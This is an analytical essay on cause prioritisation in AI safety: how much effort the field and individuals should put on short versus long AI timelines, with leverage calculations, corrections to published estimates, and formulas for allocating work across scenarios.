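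Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the published table mistakenly gives 0.14. Correcting this lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, still had the wrong figure at the end of August 2026. MacAskill's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.042, slightly less than the printed 0.043, and correcting this raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. Neither correction changes the order of the dates. With both corrections, K in 2027 is a third higher than in 2045 for Taylor and about 4% higher for MacAskill.

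Taylor and MacAskill deliberately leave out how likely each date is. To include it, multiply by the break-even multiplier. Work aimed at the short scenario S is better than work aimed at the long scenario L when

risk reduction in S ÷ risk reduction in L > p(L)/p(S) × K(L)/K(S).

The next table uses the 2027 value for S and the 2035 value for L.

| Probability of S | Threshold if K is equal | Taylor's ratio (1.29) | MacAskill's ratio (1.54) |
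|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 11.6 | 13.9 |

The correction can change the answer in a close case. If the field's total work grows 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, the eight years between the scenarios give work aimed at 2027 a multiplier of 6.0. For someone who gives S a 20% chance, that is enough to favour this work on Taylor's numbers but slightly too little on MacAskill's. At 15% growth the multiplier is 3.1, which would be too little even if K were the same at both dates.

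However, the table treats every late arrival as if it came in 2035, the best date. Ord's distribution puts about 20% of its probability within five years, 30% between then and 2038, and 50% later. His milestone differs from Forethought's, but suppose K has its 2027 value in the first period, its 2035 value in the second and its 2045 value in the third. If work cuts risk equally in the two later periods, the average K for late arrival is 0.96 times the early K using Taylor's figures and 1.19 times using MacAskill's. The threshold is then 3.8 for Taylor and 4.8 for MacAskill, compared with 4 if K were the same in all three periods. Including the worse futures of the 2040s in L therefore removes most of the advantage of 2035.

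### Separate advice for researchers, funders and future-improvers

Forethought considers it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately could achieve the extra 30% to 50% in the 2027 scenario, but it does not calculate how much anyone can reduce takeover risk at each date. It advises these people to focus on short timelines. For funders, it prefers dates closer to 2035, because money is harder to use quickly. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, the field will probably be short of skilled people and unable to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

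This advice compares only leverage, and it comes with a warning that a large difference in probability could outweigh leverage. An experienced researcher who gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 90% needs to reduce risk 12 to 14 times as much in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it, so the extra 30% to 50% falls far short. The 2027 scenario has also become more demanding since January, because by October 2026 a project aimed at it has less than fifteen months left.

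Forethought tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the future after takeover is avoided should instead aim at long timelines, such as 2045. P is probably higher then, since more people will have worked on preventing takeover and takeoff will probably be slower. Forethought is unsure whether K will be easier or harder to improve. Twenty more years of research might reveal much better ways to improve it, especially since researchers only recently began to analyse problems such as AI-assisted coups in depth. But the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

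The gain from a higher P is limited, because P can't exceed 100%. If P rises from 70% in 2027 to 90% in 2045, the same improvement in K is worth 1.29 times as much in 2045. If it rises from 50% to 100%, the improvement is worth twice as much. The difference in P strongly favours late work only for someone who expects a takeover to be very likely in the early scenario.

Loss of influence could cancel a gain of that size. MacAskill's estimate of the chance that the United States wins the race falls from 95% in 2027 to 50% in 2045. If a project to prevent coups can work only when an American company or agency leads, and the improvement it can make is otherwise the same, its leverage in 2045 is 50/95 × 90/70 = 0.68 times its leverage in 2027. The advice to aim at 2045 is therefore better suited to ideas that could be adopted anywhere, such as philosophical work on what makes a future good, than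 to projects that depend on access to today's AI companies.

Greenblatt doubts the advice on other grounds. In his reply to Ord, he says he is most sympathetic to the argument for favouring long timelines that much of the field's work should aim at better futures, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently rejects both claims, although he is very uncertain.

The size of the field somewhat supports his doubt about leverage. Few people now work on improving the future, so one more person makes a large difference. If total work on the problem grows 15% a year and returns are logarithmic, the 18 years from 2027 to 2045 give early work a 12-fold advantage. The advantage is still 3.5-fold if present work causes half of that growth. In that case, with P rising from 70% to 90%, later opportunities would have to be about 2.7 times as good as today's for work aimed at 2045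 to have as much leverage. They could be, since the subject is so new, but Taylor and MacAskill don't claim that they will be.

### Whether China will lead, and whether that would be worse

K falls after 2035 mainly because of China. Forethought gives two reasons why the United States might lose its lead, which answer the possible objection that there is no obvious reason. China may learn to make advanced chips itself. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on building chips in large numbers, and China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

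AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* broadly agrees about the timing. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expects those shares to stay much the same through 2027. China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American export controls remain weak. Strict controls that also cover manufacturing equipment might delay this until the late 2030s. American companies could then still have a large advantage in 2035, so whether China leads depends on policy as well as on the date. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, also argues that the American lead in 2028 will depend on chip controls and on stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

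Measures of the current gap between American and Chinese AI models give conflicting results, and they are little help in predicting the gap in 2045. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that American models have a clear overall lead and that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back. But Futurism quotes a Stanford report in which the best American model led by only 2.7% on one widely used ranking in March 2026.

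If China does not catch up, late futures look better. Suppose China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10% and the United States gets the rest of the probability Taylor assigns to the two countries. Her 2035 future is then worth 1.43 times her 2027 future, up from 1.31 without rounding. If the rows for values and reflection also stay at their 2035 levels, the 2045 future is about as good as the 2035 one. So someone who doubts that China will catch up should usually set a *higher* threshold for short-timeline takeover work.

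Others dispute whether Chinese leadership would be so bad. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, expects average welfare to be fairly high under a dominant Chinese Communist Party. He still thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value, because a handful of leaders would hold power and new moral ideas would be less likely to spread. He thinks Taiwan's democracy suggests that the problem is China's system of government rather than its culture.

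Wei Dai disagreed in a comment on Delaney's essay, arguing that Western government may not survive the arrival of powerful AI either, and that belief in eternal divine punishment is common in the West. He was torn, and thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese-led future. David Althaus replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people, in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. Dai suspected that careless answers had inflated the Chinese figure. A survey co-author replied that random answers were very unlikely to meet the strict definition of consistent endorsement, and that the result held when the researchers included people who had failed the attention checks.

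A different defence of Chinese leadership concerns P. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) suggests that a party determined to keep power may be more willing to stop an AI that threatens to escape control, but warns that officials in an authoritarian state might hide problems from their superiors. If the suggestion is right, a Chinese lead makes takeover less likely without improving the future after a success. That would strengthen the case for aiming trajectory work at late dates and leave K unchanged for people who work against takeover.

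### Whether the value of a scenario should count at all

There is also an objection of principle. If nobody can change how a scenario turns out, its value is irrelevant to what anyone should do. Value should therefore affect the choice only through people's ability to influence the outcome.

The principle is right, and it is why the calculation uses leverage instead of P × K. But K still matters to an alignment researcher. It is part of the researcher's influence because it determines how much is at stake in each point of takeover risk. A one-point cut in that risk adds 0.0027 in Taylor's 2035 scenario and 0.0021 in her 2027 scenario, and the difference is entirely due to K. For someone who works only on the trajectory, the value of the work depends on P and how far they can raise K, not on K's existing level.

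### How much weight the numbers can bear

Taylor and MacAskill published the estimates as a rough research note and call their simplifying assumptions too strong. Before calculating, they thought K would probably be higher on longer timelines, because a 2027 takeoff seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mostly because they had not appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes if takeoff comes later. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They consider the idea of including K more important than any of their figures.

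Their comparison of 2027 with 2035 depends mostly on the rows for values and reflection. If those two rows were the same at both dates, the ratio would be 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. These rows are also the hardest to check. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The row for extreme concentration of power is argued for more explicitly, but alone it makes the 2035 future only 5% to 8% better.

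The ratios also depend on the assumption that any future short of near-best is worth no more than an AI takeover. Many people would object that a peaceful, prosperous world with imperfect values is far better than that. If such a world is worth a tenth as much as a near-best one, the ratio of 2035 to 2027 falls from 1.31 to 1.20 for Taylor and from 1.56 to 1.16 for MacAskill. If it is worth half as much, the ratios fall to 1.05 and 1.02, and someone choosing whether to focus on preventing takeover in 2027 or in 2035 can ignore K.

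## Choosing between projects with different delays

Nobody can work on a scenario directly. People choose a book, a degree or a set of experiments, and each takes a different length of time to have any effect. A project that takes d years achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives sooner. Its expected value is the usual sum without the early dates:

expected value = V × Σₜ﹥d p(t) × leverage(t)

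where V is the size of the project and the sum covers only dates t later than d. Dividing this by the same sum over all dates gives the *retained share*, which compares the project with an equally large one that takes effect at once. It is the part of the leverage-weighted distribution that lies after d. In the earlier made-up example, where leverage fell from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, a project that takes three years keeps 65% of its value. One that takes five years keeps 48%, and one that finishes in 2038 keeps 22%.

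### Ord's book

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and then another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value he would give it if he ignored timelines.

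That figure covers only the chance of being too late. Ord adds that the greater neglectedness of the field today sometimes matters more. Let p be the probability that AI arrives before the project pays off, and M the leverage multiplier. The retained share is then

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + pM).

With p at 0.2 and M at 4, the book's relative value is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 50%. The chance that it comes out too late reduces its value by 20%. The remainder falls by another 37.5% because work counts most in the futures the book misses. At this probability, the second percentage reduction is larger than the first when M is above 2.25.

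| Chance that AI arrives first | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 53% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 70% | 54% | 37% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

The first column is Ord's calculation. Someone who shares his timelines but thinks early work has eight times the leverage should value the book at a third of its naive value, rather than 80%.

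### How much bigger the slow project has to be

A slow project is still the better choice if it is big enough. To match a quick project that helps whenever AI arrives, it has to be larger by a factor of

1 + M × p/(1 − p),

which is the reciprocal of the retained share. With a 20% chance of early arrival, this is 1 + M/4. The book must be 1.25 times as valuable as the quick project if leverage is the same in both scenarios, and twice as valuable if M is 4.

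The formula includes the "1" because the quick project is also useful if AI arrives late. If the project would be useless in that case, like the tests on today's AI systems in the first example, the 1 disappears and the factor is M/4. A book as valuable as those tests would then break even at an M of 4. It therefore helps to consider what the quick project would achieve in ten years' time before estimating how much value a delay loses.

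Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In the interview with Wiblin, transcribed in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he likewise estimated that perhaps half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should be replaced by shorter ones.

On Ord's distribution, the chance of arrival is 20% within five years and about 40% within ten (interpolated from his published points). If M is 4, then by the formula the slow option has to be between 2 and 3.7 times as valuable as the quick one to be worth choosing. The guess that half of the slow options remain the better choice therefore implies that the typical one has an advantage in that range. That fits his remark that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, but he offers no data on how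 often this is true.

Some slow projects would have far more impact than faster ones. In Wiblin's summary, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, but replies that 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for the loss. Leverage does little to change this conclusion. M would have to be 36 to cancel a tenfold advantage if the chance of early arrival is 20%, and 9 if it is 50%.

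It is harder to say whether tenfold advantages are common. Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much more to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But that took 17 years. By his own account, dozens of people were working on it five years after he first had the idea. His other example, the field of AI governance, took about ten years to grow from one researcher's plan into a discipline with hundreds of practitioners.

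Both also succeeded, and V has to be an average that includes the failures. Suppose one new organisation in twenty does 100 times as much good as its founder's best quick option, and the other nineteen do nothing. The average advantage is then 5. With a 20% chance of early arrival, founding an organisation is still the better choice at an M of 4, where it needs an advantage of 2, but it only breaks even at an M of 16.

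People may also turn such projects down because they imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless. Ord counts this as a mistake, and says there is a 1 in 5 chance he would regret the book. If a slow project is three times the size of the quick one, p is 0.2 and M is 4, then the slow project is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units and the quick project is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The slow project is worth 50% more, even though there is a 1 in 5 chance that it achieves nothing and the quick project does four units of good.

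Ord is mainly frustrated with people who tell everyone to do only work that will have a demonstrable effect within a year, though Wiblin had not heard anyone go quite that far. Someone in another profession may need a year of training before she can start in AI policy, and Ord thinks she may well be right to switch.

Training doesn't quite fit the formula, though, because a career has some effect every year, while a book has most of its effect around one date. A year of study therefore replaces a year of work even if AI arrives late, and the benefit comes in small amounts afterwards.

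### Counting decisions instead of arrivals

In *Timelines to what?*, published by the funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin (2026) considers someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. Levin assumes that the degree would make her 40% more effective in each year from when she finishes through 2036, after which the rest of her CV will matter more. Her effectiveness is otherwise constant.

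Suppose first that she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. The job gives her seven years of work before then. The degree leaves her five, each worth 1.4 years in the job, which also comes to seven, so the two options tie.

The two options are no longer tied when we consider a range of arrival dates. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, she has lost two years of work and gained nothing from the degree. If it arrives after 2036, she has gained the equivalent of 1.2 years. Levin averages over such a range in four-year periods, chosen to roughly match US presidential terms, and finds that the degree comes out slightly ahead.

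He then questions the use of arrival dates as deadlines. The most important decisions will probably be spread over the years before and after the main milestones. Some have probably been made already, and others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, protect or expand civilisation. Levin therefore proposes that the default answer to "timelines to what?" should be the dates when people make the most important decisions.

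The two kinds of date can be years apart. Levin largely defers to Greenblatt, and gives Greenblatt's median for fully automated AI research as March 2031. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed a later distribution for how the importance of decisions is spread over time: about 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point is the end of 2034, nearly four years after his median for automated research.

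This changes how much value a project loses when it is delayed. With arrival dates, each possible future has one deadline, and a project that misses it has no value in that future. With decision dates, one future can contain important decisions in all four periods, so a project that misses the first period can still affect the rest. For example, a project that pays off in March 2031 keeps 50% of its value if the deadline is fully automated AI research. If we use decision dates instead, about 29% of the importance has passed by then, so the project keeps 71%.

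The right version depends on the project. A method for controlling an AI has to exist before that AI does, so Ord's deadline suits alignment research. A policy adviser can still be useful after the deadline if people are still in charge, though Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt most plans that mature after it arrives. The 71% is therefore somewhat optimistic for plans that assume institutions will work much as they do today.

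### Levin's weights

Finally, Levin multiplies the importance of each period by the leverage of work aimed at it. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". He expects more leverage in the early period, for the same reasons as Greenblatt. Relative to decisions from 2029 to 2036, he gives decisions before 2029 three times the leverage and decisions after 2036 one third.

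| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The first and last periods nearly swap places. The slow project, which produces results in March 2031, now keeps 43% of its value, less than when automated research was a strict deadline. Switching from arrival dates to decision dates raised that share, but applying the leverage weights lowered it by more.

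The multipliers are based on limited evidence. Levin took them from the median answers to an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question, and he calls his use of those answers crude. He warns that the multipliers are "quite possibly" totally wrong, but he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

A further problem is that Levin describes the multipliers as applying to "worlds", such as those in which the crucial events come before 2029, but he applies them to periods. A decision made in 2028 may belong to a world where AI arrives in 2028 or to one where it arrives in 2040. The argument for high leverage, that few people will have had time to prepare, holds in both worlds. But the argument that late problems are hard to foresee applies less to a decision that a government makes in 2028 about AI it expects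 in 2040, because today's officials and companies will still be the ones involved. Multipliers for periods would therefore need separate estimates.

### Whether to take the degree

Levin presents his results for the degree in charts. The totals below are a reconstruction from the numbers in his text. They use the simplest reading, in which her impact in each period is the period's weight times her effectiveness, and she achieves nothing while studying. They leave out the period after 2036 because it adds the same amount to both options.

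| Period | Job, by importance | Degree, by importance | Job, with leverage | Degree, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 24 | 34 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 19 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 63 | 87 | 61 |

The degree leads by 63 to 60 before accounting for leverage but trails by 61 to 87 afterwards. Levin reaches the same two conclusions, though he describes the degree's lead in the first case as more decisive than these totals show. His method may differ, or some of the 15% may belong to decisions made before January 2027, when her choice makes no difference. If a fifth of the 15% does, the degree leads by 63 to 57 before accounting for leverage and still trails clearly afterwards, by 61 to 78.

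A small leverage advantage for the early period is enough to reverse the result. If she takes the degree, she loses 15 points multiplied by the early period's leverage, and she gains 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods, which is 18. The loss and the gain are equal when early leverage is 1.2 times later leverage. At Levin's figure of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to make up for the loss.

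| Leverage before 2029, relative to 2029–2036 | Share of total weight before 2029 | Boost the degree must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 34% | 67% |
| 3 | 44% | 100% |
| 3.9 | 50% | 130% |
| 5 | 56% | 167% |
| 9 | 70% | 300% |

Levin's assumption that the benefit stops in 2036 does not affect which option is better after leverage. If the benefit lasted indefinitely, the degree would be ahead by 119 to 100 before leverage, but it would still be behind after leverage, by 79 to 100.

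The assumption that her effectiveness is constant matters more. A new graduate in her first policy job may have little influence on the decisions of 2027 and 2028, however important they are. With Levin's multipliers, the job beats the degree only if she can be at least 40% as effective in those two years as she would be in later years without the degree. A congressional aide who already works on AI bills probably meets that threshold, while someone who would spend two years answering letters from constituents may not.

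She could also take the job now and do the degree in 2029 and 2030. If the importance of the 2029–2032 period is spread evenly over its four years, her total after leverage is 87.6, compared with 87.1 if she never studies. So nearly all of the 26-point loss comes from studying in 2027 and 2028 rather than from the degree itself. By 2029 she will also know whether AI has arrived early.

Levin says he probably won't return to his master's degree, from which he is on a four-year leave, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He considers a degree a fairly flexible investment, because it is quite useful if the early scenarios don't happen. He sees a weaker case for research aimed at late scenarios, because it misses the early period and also relies on guesses about what AI development will look like in the later one.

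### When the early period outweighs everything later

The second column of the last table is also useful for projects other than degrees. With Levin's other weights fixed, the early period accounts for more than half of the total once its multiplier passes about 3.9, because 15 × 3.9 roughly equals the later periods' combined 58 points. Above that multiplier, a project that helps only before 2029 is worth more than an equally large one that helps from January 2029 onward. If work aimed at decisions after 2036 has full leverage instead of a third, the threshold rises to 5.7.

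Levin's multiplier of 3 is not far below the first of these thresholds, and his survey evidence is too weak to show whether the true figure is above or below it. On his numbers, the choice between an early project and an equally large later one is therefore close, and a modest difference in size could decide it. At a multiplier of 3, the later project is better if it is more than 0.77 times as large as the early one.

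On these weights, delays also substantially reduce the value of projects meant for the early period. If the 44% is spread evenly over the 27 months from October 2026 to the end of 2028, a project that needs a year to take effect misses 19% of the total weight. When Ord leaves leverage out, his book loses about as much in five years.

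## Dividing a whole field's effort

In a toy example from 2023, a planner directs 500 people, the only people who will ever work on AI safety. She thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043, and she wants both scenarios to get the same amount of work. If she splits her staff evenly, the early scenario gets 2,500 person-years of work by 2033. If AI has not arrived by then, all 500 people work on the late scenario, which ends up with 7,500. To give each scenario 5,000, she has to put everyone on the early one until 2033.

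The answer is less extreme if the late date is 2038. Her staff can then do only 2,500 years of work after 2033, so she needs 75% of them on the early scenario at first. Other changes to the original example strengthen the case for starting with early AI. If she gives the early date a 70% chance and wants the work to match the probabilities, she needs 7,000 years of work by 2033, but her staff can do only 5,000. If her staff doubles after 2033, the late scenario gets 10,000 years of work even if nobody starts on it before then. Money is more flexible than staff, because she can spend a twenty-year budget in ten years but can't have her staff do twenty years of work in that time.

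### When the early advantage runs out

Matching work to probabilities is only a rule of thumb. The planner wants the division with the best expected outcome, and she can't find it from the leverage multiplier alone. One researcher can rely on the multiplier because her choice barely changes the size of either field, but a planner who moves hundreds of people to early AI makes it less neglected with each move.

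On the 2015 medians, an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was 3.3 times as valuable as one aimed at late AI, with 1 unit of work already on early AI for every 10 on late AI. That advantage can disappear quickly as people move. If 1.26 units of work move from late AI to early AI, where each unit is 1.5 times as relevant, the early field grows from 1 to 2.9 and the late field shrinks from 10 to 8.7. The ratio of values is then 0.22 × 1.5 × 8.7/2.9, or about 1, so the next person gains nothing by moving. On these figures, the early field should have been almost three times as large, but most of the work still belonged on late AI.

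Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for the two scenarios, rather than ignoring one or looking for a single strategy that suits both. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* likewise says the best strategy for a whole community is probably a mixture. The mixture is best when an extra unit of work has the same expected value whichever scenario it targets. Until then, someone can do more good by switching to the scenario where extra work is worth more.

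### A formula for the division

Let all the work that the field does before the early deadline count as 1 unit, and let x be the share of it aimed at early AI. If the deadline passes without AI, the field does another G units, all aimed at late AI. With logarithmic returns, and success worth the same in both cases, the planner should choose x to maximise

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x + G)

where p is the probability of early arrival. The two marginal values are equal when

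p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x + G),

which gives

x = p(1 + G),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the toy example, p is 0.5 and G is 1, so x is 1. The planner's rule of thumb was right for her case, because logarithmic returns make it best to divide *total* work, present and future, in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose instead that early AI has a 20% chance and that the field will do three times as much work after the early deadline as before it. The formula puts 0.2 × 4 = 80% of present effort on the early scenario, even though it is less likely. If present effort is one unit, the early scenario gets 0.8 units of work. The late scenario still gets 3.2, made up of the remaining 0.2 units and the 3 units done after the early deadline.

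The next table shows the results for other ways of dividing the effort. The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that each doubling of work adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Share of present effort on early AI | Value of an extra unit on early AI relative to late AI | Chance of success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
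| 60% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.1 |

If a field starts with 20% of its effort on early AI, each person working on late AI has a strong reason to switch. If they all switch at once, they overshoot, and the next person would do better to work on late AI. Overshooting does little harm here, though. Staying at 20% loses 1.5 points, about half of what the field would gain by doubling its present effort with the same split.

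### How much work will come later

G depends on how fast the field grows. The following figures assume an early deadline in five years, a late one in fifteen, and yearly work that grows at a constant rate.

| Yearly growth | G | Share on early AI if it has a 20% chance | Chance of early AI at which everyone should work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 60% | 33% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 78% | 26% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 100% | 19% |
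| 15% | 6.1 | 100% | 14% |
| 25% | 12.4 | 100% | 7% |

The field's staff has recently grown by more than 20% a year, so under the simple formula even a 10% chance of early AI justifies putting the whole field on it. This result depends on a great deal of future work by people who have not joined yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that effective altruism funding grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate G would be 28, and a 4% chance of early AI would justify moving everyone. The collapse of FTX soon afterwards showed that nobody can count on such growth.

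Uncertainty about G favours keeping more people on late AI. Suppose G is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5.5, which is still 3 on average. The best share for early AI drops from 80% to 45%. If little help arrives later, the late field is small and present work on late AI is worth much more. This raises the expected value of that work by more than the equally likely case of plentiful help lowers it.

### Work that carries over and work that cannot wait

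So far, the formula has treated early-aimed work as useless if AI comes late, and late-aimed work as something people could do equally well later. Let each unit of early-aimed work be worth τ units if AI comes late. Let each unit of late-aimed work done now be worth k units done after the early deadline. A k of 1 means that people can postpone the work at no cost, and a k of 3 means that a unit of it now replaces three units later, as it might if the work is recruiting. In the late case, the field then has τx + k(1 − x) + G units of work behind it. Provided that k is greater than τ, the best share is

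x = p(k + G) ÷ (k − τ),

again with a maximum of 1. If k is no greater than τ, early-aimed work is at least as useful as late-aimed work even when AI comes late, and everyone should do it. The table keeps p at 0.2 and G at 3.

| Value of late-aimed work done now (k) | τ = 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 72% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 57% | 67% | 83% |
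| 3 | 40% | 44% | 48% | 55% |
| 5 | 32% | 34% | 36% | 38% |

In the base case, 80% of the field should work on early AI. Raising k to 3 halves that share to 40%, while raising τ to 0.5 with k still at 1 moves everyone to early AI. With both changes, the share is 48%, close to the result for k alone. Transfer therefore matters a great deal if late-aimed work can wait, but rather little if it can't. At a k of 1, everyone should do early-aimed work once it keeps a fifth of its value in the late case. At a k of 3, a unit of early-aimed work would have to be worth 1.8 units of later work, so it would need to multiply nearly as well as the recruiting does.

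Greenblatt expects short-timeline work to carry over well and do little harm if AI comes late. He gives no number, but a fifth seems an easy threshold for much of today's technical research to meet. Interpretability, and research on how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't check themselves, could be useful whether AI comes early or late, unless a different kind of AI replaces today's. Forethought adds that research aimed at early AI builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Even a project whose findings become obsolete may therefore have a τ well above zero.

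Some work aimed at short timelines becomes obsolete if AI takes longer to arrive. One researcher estimates that, at any given time, a company would need about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best current alignment idea. Engineers who spend the next 18 months on today's best idea could avert disaster if AI is imminent, but if it is ten years away, other engineers will have to repeat the work with a better idea.

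The case for postponing long-timeline work is that, as Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on*, a field focused on short timelines can make new plans if AI progress turns out to be slow, but a field focused on long timelines has no time to change course if progress is fast. One of his readers concluded that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. Delaney notes that community building is an exception, because it has to happen in sequence over years and nobody can rush it at the end.

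That exception covers a lot of work. Ord lists new research fields, foundational research, doctorates, training promising students and the slow rise to a senior government post. Forethought also warns that people cannot "costlessly" defer everything that would help on long timelines. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If this kind of work compounds at that rate for ten years, k is between 2.6 and 9.3. With no transfer, the best share for early AI is then 43% at the lowest k and 26% at the highest. These values of k are probably too high for a typical project, since outside events caused some of that growth and research aimed at early AI also attracts people.

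Ord and Greenblatt could both be right, because some late-aimed projects can wait better than others. Suppose recruiting, training and similar slow projects have a k of 3 and can occupy 20% of the field's people, all other late-aimed work has a k of 1, and τ is 0.5. The best plan puts 20% of people on the slow projects, 80% on work aimed at early AI, and nobody on late-aimed work that could wait. From there, moving someone from a slow project to work aimed at early AI would lose twice as much as it gained. A field could follow this plan and still neglect long timelines if it failed to tell the two kinds of late-aimed work apart.

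### What the formula leaves out

The result again depends most on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, which some evidence suggests for young fields, the base case puts 24% of present effort on early AI instead of 80%. Under logarithmic returns, the share for early AI never falls below the probability of early AI, however large k becomes, but it can when returns diminish more slowly.

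The formula also leaves out past work. If earlier research is already worth half a unit in the early scenario and nothing in the late one, the best share of *new* effort to devote to early AI falls from 80% to 40%. So a field might be right to concentrate on early AI for several years and then wrong to continue. This could matter today, because so much existing research is about language models.

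Late-aimed work can also help in the early scenario. If it keeps a fifth of its value there, the best share for early-aimed work in the base case falls from 80% to 60%. Early-aimed work can also do damage in the late scenario. Cotton-Barratt worried that if such work became too prominent and implied too much confidence in an early date, the field would look silly when AI didn't arrive on time and would struggle to get attention for the more likely late scenario, though he thought people could guard against this. Ord similarly worries that by 2035 the public may have dismissed warnings about AI risk. If each unit of early-aimed work sets the field back by half a unit in the late scenario, τ is −0.5 and the best share is 53%.

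The formula also assumes that success is equally valuable and equally hard to influence in both scenarios. Taylor's estimates make success 1.29 times as valuable for 2035 as for 2027. Applying that ratio to the late and early scenarios changes the base case to 65%. Differences in risk could shift the result in either direction. Delaney notes that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, and the typical catastrophe might come at the 20th percentile of someone's timelines. If the risk is very high, AI may come late in most of the futures in which humanity survives, and people may do more good by preparing for those.

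Finally, the formula treats people as interchangeable. Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. He also expects policy work inside AI companies to be useful on very short timelines, US government policy work on nearly all timelines, and work on Chinese policy mainly on medium and long ones.

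Such differences can change the division as much as the probabilities do. Suppose experienced people do 40% of the field's present work and can work equally well on either scenario, while beginners do the other 60% and achieve only a third as much on early AI as on late AI. With p at 0.2 and G at 3, all the experienced people should work on early AI and all the beginners on late AI. Early AI then gets 40% of the effort, half of what it would get if everyone had the same skills.

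Delaney suggests that the field should perhaps act on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's distribution, that is around 2033. This is a useful starting point for one person's plans, but if everyone planned for 2033, nobody would be preparing for AI in 2028, and the first people to prepare for it would have very high leverage. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that people should in theory weigh the effects of their work across all timelines.

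### Whether the field is balanced now

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the field might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon. Ord worries that in 2026 it may be investing too much in them. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early AI, by which he means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on making AI go well are hedging strongly, and may even have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival. He sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He isn't sure of this, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

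Those pleas are weak evidence that the field favours early AI too much. They show what people think others should do, and advocates have most reason to plead for work that is missing. Even if the field's actual work leans heavily towards early AI, in the base case a field can put 80% of its effort into a scenario with a 20% chance and still be balanced. Ord's worry is better founded if the field is neglecting slow projects that cannot wait, and his advice is mostly about those.

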